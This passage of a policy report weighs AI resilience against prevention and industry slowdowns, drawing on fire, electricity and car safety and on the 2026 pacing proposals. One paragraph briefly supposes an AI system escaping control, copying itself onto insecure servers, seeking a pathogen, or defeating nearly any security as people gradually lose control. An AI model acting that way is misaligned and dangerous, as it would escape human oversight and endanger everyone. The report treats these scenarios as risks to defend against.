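He tells the history at greater length in his essay. Fire burned cities down until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's first power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and killed workers and passers-by, and some cities debated whether to give it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, a testing body called Underwriters Laboratories and the National Electrical Code made electricity safe.

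Zaremba calls all of this resilience, but much of it is what this report calls prevention. A hydrant limits the damage once a house is on fire. Building codes prohibit firetraps, and electrical codes require wiring that is less likely to start a fire. These codes bind the people who create the risk. If AI followed the same path, outside laboratories would test models before companies sold them, and a code would set out what the models had to withstand. OpenAI has asked Congress for something similar, so Zaremba's history fits the company's proposals on regulation better than his remark about fire.

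The history does not show that these technologies were impossible to slow, either. Nobody owned fire, but a company decided where to run each power line, and the cities that debated giving up electricity evidently thought they had a choice. They kept it because it was worth having. Zaremba also chose technologies that people embraced. Nuclear weapons would have supported the argument less well, since governments have spent decades limiting their spread.

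He does identify one important difference, which is that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but have only years to become resilient to AI. He concludes that they must build their defences alongside the technology. The same premise also supports slowing the technology down. If a city needs ten years to rewire its houses before a power station opens, it can either speed up the rewiring or delay the opening.

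### Learning through use

In a June 2026 essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that societies learn to handle a technology by using it, citing cars among his examples. OpenAI has long given a similar reason for releasing its models in stages. It withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over worries about misuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's later view that the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system". OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* applies the idea to governments, warning that if they wait for certainty, they may lose adaptation time to competitors who are "learning by doing".

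This argument has some merit. Testers at a company can't foresee everything that millions of people will do with a voice-cloning tool, and banks can't design refund rules for a type of fraud that nobody has committed yet.

Cars, however, are an awkward example, because manufacturers had to build in some of the measures that made them safer. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language version of the argument by Bernardi and colleagues, treats cars as a success because road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, but also seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. According to Imbue's *Common good*, American road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925, but seat belts became part of the federal standard only in the 1960s.

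Knowing about a danger wasn't enough to get it fixed, either. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recalls that in 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader accused General Motors of selling the Corvair despite knowing that the car was prone to roll over. The company hired detectives to look into his private life, and its president had to apologise before the Senate. If Nader was right, General Motors had already learned from experience that the car was dangerous but lacked a reason to fix it.

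The argument from exposure is that slowing development would deprive society of the lessons of the models it didn't get, not that development cannot be slowed. That loss may be small while people still have so much to learn from existing models. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, though the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was below 10% in almost every part. It also cites a study in which generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Companies could spend years learning from today's models during a pause.

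They would not learn about dangers that appear only in more powerful models. OpenAI might answer that this is why somebody has to build those models. Mowshowitz objects that a company that waits for its current system to reveal the dangers of the next will respond too late. Whether the delay matters depends on whether people can survive their errors, as Wildavsky requires.

### Harms that nobody survives

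*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* attacks learning by deployment on this ground. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and gives its author's own view. OpenAI had written that it embraces uncertainty and treats safety as a science, learning as it releases its models. The author replies that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. The author adds that scientists can use what they already know to predict an experiment's result, and have no duty to run one they expect to be fatal.

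The author also argues that a company which says its product could cause human extinction must show that it won't. Wildavsky's vaccine example suggests that people can die when such proof is demanded. But doctors can withdraw a vaccine that proves harmful. It seems reasonable to demand more evidence when no one would survive to correct the mistake, even if complete proof is too much to ask.

Elon University asked David Scott Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who runs the nonprofit Evitable, and more than 200 others how people could become resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) answered that the question assumed there would still be people. He wrote that the main thing to do is to establish an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

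The expected-loss reasoning about floods supports part of this. The town's barriers halved the value of better drains, but if a disaster would kill everyone regardless of preparation, preparing doesn't change the value of preventing it. Halving a 1% yearly chance of destruction raises a town's chance of lasting a century from about 37% to about 61%, while flood barriers that don't work against this danger don't raise it at all. A planner who has prepared for survivable harms may reasonably do less to prevent them, but it would be a mistake to apply this reasoning to extinction.

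How much prevention is worth also depends on how likely the disaster is. Krueger expects AI to surpass people at everything in roughly five years and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. Many experts disagree, but readers can take the argument seriously without accepting his figures. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. That is enough to justify spending a lot on prevention, but it doesn't establish that a ban is the right response, since a ban would also delay new medicines and might not hold.

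Krueger's claim is true of measures that help only after a disaster, such as repair funds, but it is less convincing for measures that make the disaster less likely. Secure servers give an escaped AI system fewer places to copy itself, and DNA screening could stop it, or a terrorist, from obtaining a pathogen. Bernardi and colleagues count such measures as adaptation, and one of their three main examples is the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The MIRI author doubts these defences would hold, because a sufficiently capable superintelligence could probably get round nearly any security people designed. Toner is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI takeover than to misuse, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. A defence that would fail against a superintelligence might still stop an earlier, weaker system.

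### Building AI to defend against AI

Resilience can also become a reason to build dangerous models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

His warning is needed because every developer can use the argument. If one company builds a stronger model to defend against a rival's, the rival has the same reason to build a stronger one still. If they all slowed down together, the need for new defences would also shrink. The argument is much stronger against one company slowing down alone, since that company might then have nothing to match what others had built. But a better model protects people only once it is in use, and a water utility with old software may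 gain more from an extra year to prepare than from a more capable assistant.

### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

AI companies spent the second half of 2026 discussing how to slow down, so adaptation is not the only response available. In the summer, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, doubted that the government would do much or that companies seeking profit would act without it, but thought that the signatories had recognised the problem. Each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone, much as the players in the 34-nation game bought private protection because they couldn't rely on the others.

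In August, OpenAI slowed down alone, to a limited extent. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this training while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, and that the point was "not to stop progress". The pause was short, but it shows that a company can delay a model when it wants to.

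OpenAI's leaders then went further in their statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes Pachocki calling for "extreme caution" and promising that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own as needed, though he thought broader interventions were necessary. Two days later, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". He wrote that if developers couldn't meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capabilities, they should put safety first. Lehane's essay also describes a "defenders window", a limited time to strengthen critical systems before powerful attack tools spread, which is close to Toner's buffer. Three months earlier he had argued that societies learn through use, and now he recommended both adaptation and restraint.

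On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI improvement enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, in The Brussels Times, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls to preserve democracies' lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and neither President Xi nor President Trump agreed to slow down.

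Some observers suspected the companies' motives. An executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* noted that training new models costs billions while most business customers don't fully use the existing ones, and that regulation could hurt cheaper Chinese and open rivals. These possible motives are a good reason to look closely at the rules the companies propose. But if slowing down would also save the companies money, it is harder to argue that competition makes a slowdown impossible.

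By early December the proposals had led to further proposals and a few voluntary steps. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models had improved on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and suggested using it to measure the pace of progress. American senators called for action, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offered to help with pacing. A week later, *AI #197* described a second essay by Amodei, which set out five things that AI legislation should include, and an announcement that OpenAI would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company. In the same weeks OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and reviewers praised a new Google model, Gemini Neon. Apparently no law or agreement yet obliged any of these companies to slow down.

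The companies' leaders have thus rejected the idea that adaptation is the only response. A critic could fairly reply that society has had to adapt anyway, because companies kept releasing new models. But this objection is to what companies and governments did, and it would hold even if nobody had written a resilience plan.

### Whether resilience is a complement

Most defenders of AI resilience say they want it in addition to controls on developers. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement, and the plain-language version of their paper calls it a "backup plan" for when safeguards fail. Toner supports delaying open versions of new models. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to offering resilience as an alternative to those controls, though they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

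CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening* (2026), which concerns power grids, is less careful. It has a section headed "Resilience Over Prevention" and dismisses moratoriums on new data centres on the grounds that perfect prevention is impossible in complex systems. That is true, but it doesn't follow that imperfect prevention is useless. A grid operator who drills her staff for a blackout will still want fewer blackouts. The article later calls for resilience and "not just prevention", which is much more reasonable than the heading.

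A plan can call resilience a complement without committing to anything, so a useful test is whether it states when a developer ought to wait. Zaremba's essay doesn't. Lehane's September essay does, although it leaves the standards to be agreed.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that people would need resilience even during a pause. A pause on training would not recall the open models that people have already downloaded, repair the flaws that AI has already found or stop anyone from cloning a voice. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a regime which relies on controlling a few companies could collapse after a single discovery that made training much cheaper, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. This is a reason not to rely on restriction alone, though they present it as a reason to choose resilience over restriction. A pause also does little good if nobody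 uses the time. The water utilities in the example gained from a year's delay only because they had already started work.

The climate experiments give little reason to expect that people would demand more of developers if they felt unprotected, since learning about adaptation did not generally lower support for cutting emissions. Opposing resilience to create that pressure would also put the risk on the clinic with one IT employee, which has no say in whether a company trains its next model.
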